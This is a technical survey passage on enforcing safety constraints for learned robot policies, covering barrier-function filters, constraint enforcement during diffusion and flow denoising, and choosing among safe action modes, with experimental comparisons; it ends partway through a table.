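The test, SafeLIBERO, consists of 1,600 simulated runs of household tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the robot's path. The underlying policy was π0.5, a flow-matching model. The gripper could only move in straight lines in one set of tests and could also rotate in the other.

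| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision, no rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Runs without a collision, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, no rotation | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task success, with rotation | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose because the filter reduced collisions, which often knock over objects that then block the target. On the longest tasks, however, success with rotation fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, partly because the filter can push the robot into positions that were rare in the policy's training data.

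The layer comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet 31% of the runs with rotation had a collision. The proof assumes that the system picks the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids enclose the real objects. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these assumptions, such as choosing the wrong object or locating it inaccurately. The outlier removal can also cause collisions, because it always discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which may include real parts of the obstacle. The constraint covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. The real-robot tests covered two tasks and have no published success rates.

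*SafeDojo*, which proposes a competing method, tested AEGIS on a different policy that had already learned from collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles near the target, adding the filter lowered task success from 52.1% to 32.4%. The share of successful runs that were free of collisions rose from 75% to 88%, but the filter prevented so many successes that the share of all runs that succeeded without a collision fell from 39.0% to 28.5%. The benefit of a plug-in filter therefore depends on the underlying policy, and the improvement seen with π0.5 may not carry over to others.

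### Rules about what the robot is carrying

Some actions are unsafe even when the robot hits nothing, such as carrying a cup of water over a laptop. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a CBF filter for common-sense rules against such actions.

Their system first combines 50 to 200 depth images into a 3D map of labelled objects. A language model, GPT-4o, then answers questions about the object the robot is holding and each object in the scene. The answers lead to three kinds of rules:

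- Forbidden positions, such as "above the laptop". The program stretches the laptop's shape upward beyond the robot's reach and treats the whole volume as an obstacle.
- Caution near certain objects. The program changes how quickly h may fall, in one demonstration from h² to h²/4 per second, so the robot approaches more slowly.
- Limits on rotation, so that a cup stays upright. The program adds a penalty for tilting to the quantity it minimizes.

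The tilt rule is soft because a strict version could leave the quadratic program without a solution. The soft rule reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75% compared with carrying a dry sponge, but it does not guarantee that the water stays in the cup.

The filter runs 45 times per second. In the main test, people remotely controlled a Franka arm for 40 runs with each of three setups. The table shows the average share of time steps that violated any of the strict constraints, for five of the eight combinations of scene and object.

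| Scene and object held | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in the other three combinations either. These zeros show that the quadratic program enforced the rules it received, but not that the rules were complete. On a test set of over 50 rules, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones when prompted about each pair of objects separately, but only 78% when prompted for all the rules at once. Any rule it misses leaves a hazard unconstrained. With separate prompts, 40% of the rules it proposed were unnecessary, and these restrict the robot's movement. Brunke and colleagues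 adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on their validation data, so the 99% may be optimistic for new kitchens and objects.

They also applied the filter to diffusion policies for five transport tasks in a real kitchen. It stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurized spray can on a stove. They did not report how often the filtered policies completed a useful task. All the scenes were static apart from the object in the gripper, so the experiments do not cover someone sliding the laptop under the cup while the robot moves.

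The filter can also help people collect demonstrations for training a policy. In a user study, people moving a bottle by remote control completed 132 transports per hour with the filter and 120 without it. The share of time spent violating the rules fell from 5% to zero, so a policy trained on the filtered demonstrations would have no such violations to imitate.

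## Enforcing constraints while the actions are being generated

A safety filter changes an action after the policy has finished generating it, so the policy cannot adapt the rest of the chunk to the change. If a program instead corrects the chunk between denoising steps, the remaining steps can turn the corrected chunk into a motion that resembles the demonstrations.

Suppose a gripper sample is heading left, toward the person's arm, and the program moves it to +0.10 m, the nearest safe offset. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the network's best estimate of the clean offset becomes +0.28 m, close to where the operators passed on the right. If the remaining noise is only 0.01 m, the estimate is +0.12 m. If the program moves the sample after the last step, it stays at +0.10 m, at the edge of the safe set, where the operators almost never went.

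Enforcing constraints during denoising is difficult because the safety requirement applies only to the finished chunk, and a half-denoised chunk is still partly noise. The methods below differ mainly in the constraints they place on the noisy chunk. All work on a pretrained policy without retraining, provided the engineer has access to the denoising steps. Researchers tested most of them on diffusion planners. A planner's chunks contain the robot's future states, with or without the actions, so a program can evaluate h directly on the chunk.

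### Steering by the slope of a cost

Let D(Aᵏ) stand for the policy's ordinary denoising step, including its fresh noise. The noisy chunk is a mixture, Aᵏ = a_k A⁰ + s_k ε, in which the noise schedule fixes a_k and s_k. Solving for A⁰ gives the predicted clean chunk, which is what the policy would output if it removed all the noise at once:

Â = ( Aᵏ − s_k ε_θ(O, Aᵏ, k) ) / a_k

Cost-gradient guidance, the mildest method, computes the cost c of this prediction and pushes the noisy chunk in the direction that lowers it:

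Aᵏ⁻¹ = D(Aᵏ) − w ∇c(Â)

where w sets the strength of the push. The cost needs a slope. A cost of 1 for unsafe chunks and 0 for safe ones has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so guidance would do nothing. For the gripper, the shortfall max(0, 0.10 − y) would work, because it shrinks steadily as the offset y approaches the safe side.

Guidance approximates sampling from the original policy reweighted by exp(−λc), the same distribution that training with a fixed penalty targets. Even exact sampling would therefore leave some probability on unsafe chunks, and in practice the next denoising step may undo part of the correction. The same is true of guidance that uses a barrier function. CoBL-Diffusion (Mizuta and Leung, 2024), for example, guides denoising with a reward built from a CBF and a Lyapunov function, which measures progress toward the goal, so the barrier encourages safety without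 guaranteeing it.

### Limiting the average violation

Guidance leaves the engineer to choose w. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, adjust the strength automatically during sampling, in the same way that constrained training adjusts λ. They look for the distribution q closest to the policy p that satisfies a limit on the average:

minimize KL(q ‖ p) subject to E[g(A)] ≤ 0

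Here g is positive when a chunk violates the constraint, so g = −h. Their primal-dual method alternates between two updates:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = Aᵏ + (b_k/2) ( ∇log p(Aᵏ) − λ ∇g(Aᵏ) ) + √b_k n

λ ← max( 0, λ + η E[g(Aᵏ)] )

The step size b_k comes from the noise schedule, n is fresh Gaussian noise, and ∇log p is the denoising direction, equal to −ε_θ/s_k. An augmented version adds a squared penalty whose weight increases at every step. ALGD adds a similar penalty during training.

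A constraint on the average can hold even when many individual samples are unsafe. In the gripper example, h = y − 0.10, and its average is zero when one sample in three goes left: (2/3) × 0.20 − (1/3) × 0.40 = 0. A third of the samples could therefore hit the person's arm without violating the constraint. Zhang and colleagues point out that an engineer can instead constrain the average of max(0, g), which is zero only if violations have zero probability. But the sampler would then need an infinite λ to meet the constraint exactly. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the number of denoising steps goes to infinity, whereas many robot policies use 5 or 10.

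The method is fast because it needs only gradients. In the larger of two simulated mazes, the total violation along a planned path averaged 12.4 without constraints, 0.069 with the primal-dual method and 0.033 with the augmented one. Each denoising step took 2.8 or 2.9 milliseconds with these two methods, compared with 2.2 for the unconstrained planner. Two stricter methods, projection and SafeDiffuser, produced plans with no violations but took 8.3 and 222 milliseconds per step.

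### Projecting the noisy chunk

Projection replaces the chunk with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint, after every denoising step:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = Π( D(Aᵏ) ), where Π(B) is the safe chunk A that minimizes ‖A − B‖²

If the last projection succeeds, the finished chunk is in the safe set, whatever noise the sampler drew. For a simple constraint such as a speed limit, projection is fast and reliable. The safe set is not convex around obstacles, so a numerical solver may stop at a poor local solution or fail to find any solution.

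The larger problem is that projection applies a constraint meant for finished plans to plans that are still noisy. Suppose a waypoint's clean position is +0.30 m, well on the safe side of a boundary at +0.10 m. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.50 m, the noisy waypoint falls below the boundary about 34% of the time. Projection then moves it to the boundary, even though the clean position was safe. In a chunk with many such waypoints, projection moves about a third of them at every step with this much noise, so the network receives an input unlike those it was trained on.

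Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect by sampling from a two-dimensional Gaussian with a circle cut out. The projected samples crowd along the edge of the circle, while samples from the Lagrangian methods are more spread out. For a robot, waypoints crowded at the edge of the safe set give a path with the least possible clearance.

### A barrier that acts on the noise

A gentler approach lets the noisy chunk start outside the safe set and requires it to approach at a certain rate. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, did this by applying the CBF condition to the denoising process. They treat each waypoint as a small moving object whose velocity is the change that one denoising step makes, divided by the step length Δ:

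v = ( D(Aᵏ) − Aᵏ ) / Δ

A quadratic program then finds the closest velocity u that satisfies the condition at every waypoint:

minimize ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −r h, then set Aᵏ⁻¹ = Aᵏ + Δu

The constant r is a rate per unit of denoising time. The program has the same form as the previous section's filter, but here nothing physical is moving, so r does not limit how fast the robot approaches an obstacle.

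A conference version, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, describes three variants, and all of them include a change to the original condition:

- The robust version adds a small margin γ and requires ∇h · u ≥ −r(h − γ) from the first step to the last.
- The relaxed version requires ∇h · u ≥ −r(h − γ) − wq. The program can choose the slack q but pays for it in the objective. In the maze tests, the weight w is 100 until the last ten steps, where it drops to zero and the condition becomes strict.
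- The time-varying version replaces h ≥ 0 with h ≥ σ. The threshold σ starts below the h of the initial noise and rises to zero, and the condition becomes ∇h · u ≥ σ̇ − r(h − σ), where σ̇ is the rate at which σ rises.

The relaxed and time-varying versions exist because the robust version can trap waypoints. Once a noisy waypoint is on the safe side of an obstacle, the condition prevents it from crossing back through, even if the rest of the path settles on the other side. The waypoint stays at the obstacle's edge, and the path jumps between it and its neighbour. In 100 maze runs, every path from the robust version had at least two trapped waypoints. With the relaxed version, 46% of paths had at least one and 17% had at least two. The time-varying version had similar rates.

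A robot cannot make a jump between waypoints, and the straight line between them can cross an obstacle even when both satisfy h ≥ 0. Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust version only if all obstacles, and all groups of overlapping obstacles, are convex. If the shapes are hard to analyse, they suggest running all three versions and choosing the path with the fewest traps.

The quadratic program raised the time per denoising step from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds. A formula that considers only the two most critical constraints cut this to 0.007 seconds, with little effect on task scores. The condition can also be skipped in the early steps. Applying it only at the last step was not enough to make the path safe, but applying it at the last three was, and applying it at the last ten made the paths smoother.

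### What the SafeDiffuser proof covers

The 2023 proof has a gap when the chunk starts outside the safe set, which is the usual case because it starts as noise. With the linear rate r, the condition guarantees only that the violation shrinks exponentially:

−h(end) ≤ −h(start) × e^(−rT)

where T is the total denoising time. The right-hand side is never zero, so the condition allows the sample to approach the boundary forever without crossing it. To finish the argument, the proof relies on the sampler's random noise. If each step has a probability p of knocking a nearby sample over the boundary, the probability that this happens within j steps is 1 − (1 − p)^j, which is close to 1 when j is large. The theorem accordingly promises safety with "almost probability 1". That is a statement about probability, with no stated value for p, and it gives no help with a flow-matching policy that adds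 no noise during sampling.

How much the gap matters depends on rT. The maze planner used 256 denoising steps plus 50 extra ones, so the remaining violation was tiny. The worst values of h were about −0.0000002 and −0.0000005, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to numerical errors. A robot policy with ten steps leaves less time to correct a violation. If a gripper sample starts at h = −0.40 m and rT is 3, the condition allows it to finish at h = −0.40 × e^(−3) m, or about 2 cm inside the forbidden area.

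The margin γ in the 2025 version closes the gap. The sample now approaches the line h = γ instead of h = 0, so it can cross the real boundary on the way. The proof requires

γ ≥ |γ − h(start)| × e^(−rT)

For the same gripper sample, a γ of 2.1 cm is enough. A noise sample that starts 1.5 m outside needs 7.9 cm, so a fixed margin works only for samples that start within a certain distance. With few denoising steps, an engineer should calculate γ after drawing the noise or use a higher rate. In the maze tests, γ was 0.01 and the smallest h in any run with the robust version was 0.010, as the theorem predicts.

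The time-varying version needs no margin, but its threshold must reach its final value exactly. In the maze tests, the threshold follows a smooth curve that ends at 0.993 on a scale where the full obstacle is 1. The theorem therefore allows a violation of up to 0.007, though none occurred.

Even with these repairs, the guarantee depends on the denoising steps being small. The program uses the slope of h at the start of each step, so after a large step past a curved obstacle, h can differ from the value calculated from that slope. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the denoising velocity can introduce errors.

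### A tube that tightens as the noise falls

Another way to avoid the endless approach is to start with a safe set so large that it contains the noise and then shrink it on a schedule. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, define a relaxed safety function

h̃_k = h(Aᵏ) + e_k

The allowance e_K at the start is at least as large as the initial violation, and e₀ at the end is zero. At every step, the program looks for the smallest change u to the denoising velocity, with Aᵏ⁻¹ = D(Aᵏ) + Δu, that satisfies

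h̃_{k−1} ≥ (1 − αΔ) h̃_k

The proof is by induction. The choice of e_K makes the first h̃ nonnegative, and if αΔ ≤ 1, each later h̃ is nonnegative because the one before it is. The allowance is zero at the last step, so h̃₀ equals h and the finished chunk is safe. For a gripper sample that starts at −0.40 m and takes ten steps, a linear schedule lowers the permitted violation to 0.36 m, then 0.32 m, and so on to zero.

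The proof covers every possible noise sequence because the program draws the noise for each step before calculating the correction. A controller of a physical system cannot do this because it can detect a disturbance only after calculating the correction.

SafeDiffuser's time-varying version already tightened its constraint during sampling. Gadginmath and colleagues add a proof for the separate steps that a computer actually takes, as well as a bound on how far the corrections can move the policy's distribution:

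KL(safe ‖ original) ≤ ½ E[ Σ ‖u_k‖² Δ / g_k² ]

where g_k is the noise strength at step k. A correction of a given size costs less when the noise is strong, which is a reason to make corrections early. For a flow-matching policy without sampling noise, g_k is zero and the bound says nothing.

The program that Gadginmath and colleagues run approximates the one in the proof. The exact condition involves h at the next chunk, which is hard to solve for, so the program replaces h with a straight-line approximation. They do not bound the error that accumulates over the steps. The direction of the error depends on the constraint. The distance to a single point curves upward, so a straight line underestimates it and the approximation is conservative. A limit on a squared quantity, such as jerkiness or contact energy, has an h that curves downward, so the approximation can accept a slightly unsafe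 chunk.

Their robot experiment has a constraint of this second type. A pretrained diffusion policy for Push-T had to keep the average squared change in direction and speed between waypoints below a threshold. The unconstrained policy exceeded the threshold 14 times per episode on average. With the tube, it never did so in 100 episodes, and its task reward stayed at 0.92. The tube increased the time to generate a chunk from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The constraint applied only to the commands, and Gadginmath and colleagues note that avoiding collisions would require a model of how commands change the robot's state.

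They also recommend a schedule that tightens early, but the image-generation test they base this on does not settle which timing is better. In that test, an exponential schedule had a maximum approximation error of 5.8 in a single step, compared with 22.7 for a cubic schedule, which they describe as tightening late. But by their formulas, both schedules tighten early, with the cubic one having 12.5% of its allowance left at the halfway point and the exponential one 18%.

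A separate attempt shows how much the tube depends on h. With CLIP scores and neural classifiers as safety functions for image content, some unsafe images received high scores, so the condition held from the start and the program made no corrections.

### Constraining only the predicted result

Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, drop all requirements on the noisy chunk. They start from an ideal problem: find the smallest total steering of the denoising process that makes every finished chunk safe. This problem is intractable, because the effect of an early push depends on all the later passes through the network and on noise that the sampler has yet to draw. Their method, DiRecT, replaces it with a small problem at each step. The program takes the ordinary denoising step, computes the predicted clean chunk Â from the result, and looks for a safe chunk Z near it:

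Z = the safe chunk that minimizes λC(Z) + m_k ‖Z − Â‖²

Aᵏ⁻¹ = D(Aᵏ) + a_{k−1} (Z − Â)

C is an optional cost, such as path length, and the noise schedule determines the weight m_k. The program then scales the difference between Z and Â by a_{k−1} and adds it to the noisy chunk. It doesn't move a noisy waypoint that lies inside an obstacle as long as the network predicts that the finished waypoint will be clear of the obstacle.

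At the last step, the program returns Z, so the finished chunk is safe if the solver finds a safe solution to this last problem. The proof relies only on this step, so it would also hold if the program ignored the constraint until then and projected once. The earlier corrections keep the motion natural and leave less for the last step to repair. An engineer still needs a fallback in case the solver fails.

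The predicted clean chunk is also unreliable early in sampling, when it is an average over possible routes. For the bottle in the original example, the prediction at a noise level of 1 m was about −0.05 m, close to the bottle, although hardly any finished sample goes there. A correction at that stage responds to a collision that would not have happened. Giaretta and colleagues corrected only the second half of the denoising steps in their maze and manipulation tests, which probably avoids most of these unnecessary corrections.

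### How the methods compare

Giaretta and colleagues compared DiRecT with five alternatives in simulation. In two maze tasks, a ball had to reach a goal past obstacles that were absent from the training data. The planner generated one path of 384 points, and a simple controller followed it. In the manipulation task, a robot arm had to move its tip past six pillars, one of them enlarged, and avoid two additional forbidden regions. The robot planned 16 steps at a time and executed 4 of them. The safe rate is the share of 100 runs in which the executed movement, not just the plan, had no violations. The augmented Lagrangian method comes from Constrained Diffusers.

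| Method | Broad maze: safe rate | Score | Time per plan | Narrow maze: safe rate | Score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.00 | 1.60 | 0.3 s | 0.00 | 1.60 | 0.3 s |
| Guidance | 0.04 | 1.59 | 3.6 s | 0.00 | 1.62 | 3.6 s |
| Projection | 0.22 | 1.12 | 46 s | 0.78 | 0.16 | 113 s |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | −0.01 | 5.7 s | 0.00 | 0.16 | 6.0 s |
| SafeDiffuser (robust) | 0.04 | 1.19 | 149 s | 0.00 | 0.74 | 510 s |
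| DiRecT | 0.97 | 1.50 | 18 s | 0.94 | 1.62 | 98 s |

The score measures how well the ball completed the task. Projection was safe in 78% of the runs in the narrow maze, but its low score there suggests that the ball seldom reached the goal. In the broad maze, the ball spent an average of 0.45 time steps inside obstacles with DiRecT, and the next-lowest average was 25.5, with guidance. In the narrow maze, the average was 0.23 with DiRecT, and the next lowest was 37.3, with projection.

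| Method | Manipulation: safe rate | Reached the target | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.22 s |
| Guidance | 0.88 | 0.98 | 6.6 s |
| Projection | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.4 s |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.22 | 0.84 | 4.2 s |
| SafeDiffuser (robust) | 0.37 | 0.82 | 18.9 s |
| DiRecT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 s |

These differences are large, but the DiRecT paper also modified every method it compared against. It added a linear model of the system's dynamics to each constrained method, which SafeDiffuser's quadratic program, for example, did not originally include. It applied projection only in the second half of the denoising steps, although the original method projects throughout. It tested only the robust version of SafeDiffuser, the one that trapped waypoints in every maze run in the original SafeDiffuser tests. It also used a general-purpose solver for SafeDiffuser.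 At the 0.007 seconds per step that Xiao and colleagues report for their formula, 256 steps would take about 2 seconds instead of 149, though their figure comes from different hardware and doesn't include the dynamics model.

The obstacles in the mazes follow the layout from the SafeDiffuser experiments, where the robust version satisfied the obstacle constraints in all 100 runs. Both results can be right because those constraints applied to the waypoints of the planned path. If the path jumps across an obstacle between two safe waypoints, it satisfies the constraints but fails when a ball has to follow it.

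Two further experiments indicate where DiRecT's approach matters most. In the first, up to 20 robots shared a map and had to avoid one another, avoid obstacles and respect a speed limit. DiRecT had a higher safety rate than every other method, including one that generated the paths freely and projected them once at the end, which supports the claim that the earlier corrections are useful. In the second, two simulated agents pushed blocks, and the only constraint was a speed limit. DiRecT and projection after every step both met the limit in every sample, but DiRecT took 0.37 seconds instead of 0.49 and produced more varied pairs of paths. With a constraint this simple, an engineer could reasonably use either.

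Computing time rules out some uses. A plan that takes 18 or 98 seconds to compute is useful only if nothing moves in the meantime. The 0.69 seconds needed to compute a manipulation plan would just fit between two of Atlas's plans, but the new plan would be safe only for the position a person's hand was in before the computation began.

### From a safe plan to a safe movement

Every guarantee in this section applies only to the finished chunk. Zhang and colleagues also measured constraint violations when the robot carries out a plan. Their planner generates only future states, so a second network, an inverse dynamics model, works out which action should take the robot from its current state to the next planned one. The robot executes that action and plans again. They tested two simulated robots with limits on how fast one joint may turn: Hopper, which has one leg, and Swimmer, a chain of segments.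 The table gives the average violations in the plans and in the actual movement.

| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Projection | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

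The plans from SafeDiffuser and projection always satisfied the limit on both robots, but the robots still broke it when they moved. On Swimmer, the methods' ranking reversed between plans and movements, because the Lagrangian methods had slightly imperfect plans but almost no violations in the movement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the Lagrangian plans staying closer to the expert data, where the inverse dynamics model is more accurate. A strict projection can produce a sequence of states that satisfies every constraint but that no actions can achieve. A reviewer should therefore check whether a reported violation rate refers to plans or to movements.

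Part of the remedy is to put a barrier condition into the plan itself, along physical time. For successive planned states x_t and x_{t+1}, Zhang and colleagues require

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(x_t)

so that the plan approaches a limit gradually. This is separate from SafeDiffuser's condition, which compares successive versions of the same waypoint as the noise falls. Adding the physical condition reduced the average violations in the movement for all four constrained methods in the table, on both robots. With SafeDiffuser on Hopper, they fell from 1.13 to 0.28.

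In a third task, a ball had to avoid a second, moving ball whose future path was unknown. The first ball violated the safety constraint 37.7% of the time with no constraint enforced, 25.8% with projection, 21.9% with SafeDiffuser, and 2.2% and 1.6% with the two Lagrangian methods. Replanning after every action helps with moving obstacles, but none of these methods eliminated violations.

Streaming flows make sampling time the same as physical time. A streaming flow starts near the robot's latest action and sends each point along the flow to the robot as the next command, so the robot moves before a whole chunk is finished. A CBF condition on the flow then limits the commanded motion directly, as an ordinary filter would. However, later sampling steps cannot revise earlier motion, because the robot has already carried it out. A constrained streaming flow can therefore stop in front of an obstacle,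 as a filtered policy can. The guarantee also assumes that the robot follows the commanded velocity.

D-SafeMPC keeps sampling time separate from physical time and refines the plan with a dynamics model at each step. The constraint then applies to states that the model predicts the robot will reach, so a plan can't satisfy it just by having waypoints that jump across an obstacle. But if the model is inaccurate, the robot may still violate the constraint unless the constraint includes a margin for the model's error.

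The DiRecT experiments illustrate how large that error can be. Giaretta and colleagues fitted their linear maze model to almost 4 million recorded transitions and imposed it as a strict constraint on every plan. The error in each step was small, but it accumulated over the whole path. As a result, they could not run the planned actions directly and needed a tracking controller to keep the ball near the path. Even with the controller, the ball hit an obstacle in 3 of 100 runs in the broad maze and 6 of 100 in the narrow one.

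## Choosing among several modes when some are unsafe

A program that corrects an unsafe action usually moves it to the nearest safe one, which can be a poor choice when the policy has several modes. In the gripper example, every sample from the left-hand route ends up at +0.10 m, the closest offset that clears the person's arm. That is 6.7 standard deviations from the centre of the right-hand route, where the policy's probability density is over 4 billion times higher. The gripper also has no margin, so a tracking error of 1 cm to the left violates the constraint. Because the safety function covers only the arm, the gripper now passes the bottle at a third of the distance the operators kept.

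This happens in 60% of decisions. Requiring an offset of at least +0.15 m would add a margin, but the samples would cluster at +0.15 m, still five standard deviations from what the operators usually did. An offset of +0.30 m would be better in every respect, and the policy produces it in four out of ten samples.

In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) tested projection, which executes the nearest safe chunk, on a harder task. A simulated arm had to move a cube from a shelf to a table, past obstacles that were absent from its training data. With projection, the arm collided in only 6% of runs, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 75% to 59%. In avoiding the obstacles, it often moved away from the cube too.

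### Drawing again instead of correcting

Rejection sampling discards an unsafe chunk and draws another from fresh noise until one passes the check. The accepted samples follow the policy's own distribution, restricted to the safe set:

p(y | safe) = p(y) / P(safe) if h(y) ≥ 0, and zero otherwise

The reweighting formula approaches this distribution as the penalty λ grows without limit. For the gripper, the distribution is the right-hand route with its shape unchanged.

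On average, the gripper needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 draws to get a safe chunk. If the program draws 8 chunks in parallel, all of them are unsafe with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, and the robot then needs a fallback, such as braking. If the check is correct and the fallback is always safe, the constraint holds however many draws fail, and the number of draws affects only how often the robot needs the fallback. With 28 draws, that would be less than once in a million decisions.

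The method becomes impractical when safe chunks are rare. If one chunk in a thousand is safe, 8 draws fail more than 99% of the time. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) repairs candidates instead of discarding them. Its planner has no learned policy and scores 20,000 candidate trajectories per denoising step with a known model and cost function. In each candidate, it keeps the commands for as long as the vehicle could still brake safely afterwards, then replaces the rest with braking. In 100 simulated parking trials with a tractor and trailer, the planner always reached the goal with no violations, while a penalty on unsafe states led to violations in 36% of trials. The planner also repairs the final trajectory, because it averages the candidates and the average of two safe routes can be unsafe.

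CS-Pi, the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, works with a learned flow-matching policy and combines redrawing with projection. It draws a chunk and, if the chunk is unsafe, finds the nearest safe one, A_c. It then adds noise to A_c and lets the policy denoise the result:

A_n = n A_c + (1 − n) ε, with n = k / (k + δ)

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise, δ is the distance the projection moved the chunk, and k is a constant. After rescaling, the added noise has a standard deviation of δ/k. An almost safe chunk therefore gets too little noise to leave its route, while one that was far from safe gets enough to switch routes. The loop repeats until a chunk is safe or the program reaches its attempt limit.

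For a gripper sample at −0.30 m, δ is 0.40 m. With k = 4, the program adds noise of 0.10 m around +0.10 m. If the network is perfect, 82% of these noisy samples end up on the right-hand route, compared with 40% of fresh draws.

The shelf experiment covered 150 tasks. "Safe success" means that the robot placed the cube without any collision.

| Method | Safe success | Runs with a collision | Network evaluations per run |
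|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| SafeDiffuser | 13.3% | 19.3% | 240 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 3.3% | 271 |

Rejection sampling still led to many collisions, presumably because it sometimes ran out of draws before finding a safe chunk. In a simpler two-dimensional task, SafeDiffuser had no collisions and reached the goal every time. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that barrier methods can push a sample out of an obstacle but do not redraw it from another mode.

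In tests with a real arm picking up an apple, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8 and the unconstrained policy in 2. The difference between CS-Pi and projection could easily be due to chance. The loop also has no proof that it will find a safe chunk. If it doesn't find one, CS-Pi can execute the nearest safe chunk, which brings back the original problem. CS-Pi also considers only one chunk at a time, so it may pick a route that is safe now but has no safe continuation.

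### Keeping to one route from chunk to chunk

The policy starts each chunk from new noise, so it can choose one side of the bottle and then change to the other. If the probability of choosing each side stayed the same as the gripper moved, two successive chunks would choose different sides 48% of the time. In practice, moving toward one side changes what the cameras show and usually makes that side more likely. Switching is most likely near the point where the routes divide, and a late switch can take the arm back across the bottle.

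A robot that executes more of each chunk has fewer opportunities to switch modes but reacts more slowly. The method in *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) adjusts this trade-off as the robot moves. It generates a chunk at every time step, keeps the actions from earlier chunks that apply to the current moment, and chooses among them.

*SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on ten long simulated tasks. The policy, π0.5, generated actions in chunks of 50 and executed 10 from each, leaving 40 as a reference for the next chunk. Without any remedy, the motion was about twice as jerky at the boundaries between chunks as within them, and the robot completed 94.8% of the tasks.

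Temporal ensembling, which averages the overlapping predictions, made the motion very smooth but reduced success to 82.7%, probably because it mixes incompatible routes. Real-time chunking treats the old actions as a partly completed sequence and has the policy fill in the rest. It cut jerkiness at the boundaries by 54% and kept success at 95.1%, but denoising took 22% longer because it required computing gradients through the network.

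SEAM avoids those gradients. After each denoising step, it moves the first 20 actions of the new chunk slightly toward the unused actions from the old one, and the pull gets stronger as the noise falls. Jerkiness at chunk boundaries fell by 28%, the success rate was 95.7%, and denoising took only 1% longer. Another method, bidirectional decoding, samples several chunks and searches them for one that continues the old chunk well.

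If the policy can be retrained, it can also learn to continue the previous chunk. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a policy on chunks whose opening actions are partly known, with less and less information about the later ones. At run time, the unused actions from the previous chunk serve as the known actions. In five tasks on real robots, motion was about 10% smoother than with real-time chunking, and the tasks took about 10% less time. The robots hesitated less because they switched routes less often.

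These methods all assume that the old plan is still good. If a person reaches into its path, a method that favours continuity pulls the new chunk toward the person's arm. The program should check the old plan's unused actions against the current safe set and stop using them as a reference if they fail. If several new chunks are safe, it can choose the one closest to the old plan, which prevents needless switching without putting continuity ahead of safety.

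### Filtering the whole mixture at once

A predictive safety filter normally looks for a safe plan close to the one the policy proposed. If that plan leads into a blocked route, the closest safe plan may be to stop in front of the obstacle. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the policy's modes instead of a single plan. They represent the modes as a Gaussian mixture over whole trajectories x:

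P(x) = Σ α_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m)

Each mode m has a weight α_m, a mean trajectory μ_m and a covariance Σ_m. The filter looks for a safe trajectory whose distribution Q is as close as possible to P. Q is a very narrow Gaussian centred on the planned trajectory. As its width shrinks to zero, minimizing KL(Q ‖ P) becomes equivalent to a simpler problem:

minimize −log P(x), subject to the vehicle's dynamics and all safety constraints

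The filter solves this single problem at every time step, however many modes there are.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the choice of direction affects the plan. KL(Q ‖ P) averages over the filter's plan, so it is large if the plan lies where the policy would rarely go. KL(P ‖ Q) averages over the policy's distribution, so it is large if the plan is far from even one of the policy's modes, including a blocked one. For the gripper, minimizing KL(P ‖ Q) with a narrow Gaussian would put the plan at the mean of the two routes, −0.06 m, and the constraint would then move it to +0.10 m. Minimizing KL(Q ‖ P) over the safe offsets gives +0.30 m, the centre of the right-hand route.

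Jun and Joa tested their mixture filter on a simulated car that could park in any of four places. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the modes with the highest initial weights. The other 50 had no such wall. They compared the filter with two others. The single-mode filter followed only the highest-weighted mode, while the parallel filter corrected each mode separately and executed the result with the highest predicted short-term reward. The table shows how many of the 50 runs reached a parking place with planning horizons of 1 and 2 seconds.

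| Filter | Wall, 1 s | Wall, 2 s | No wall, 1 s | No wall, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
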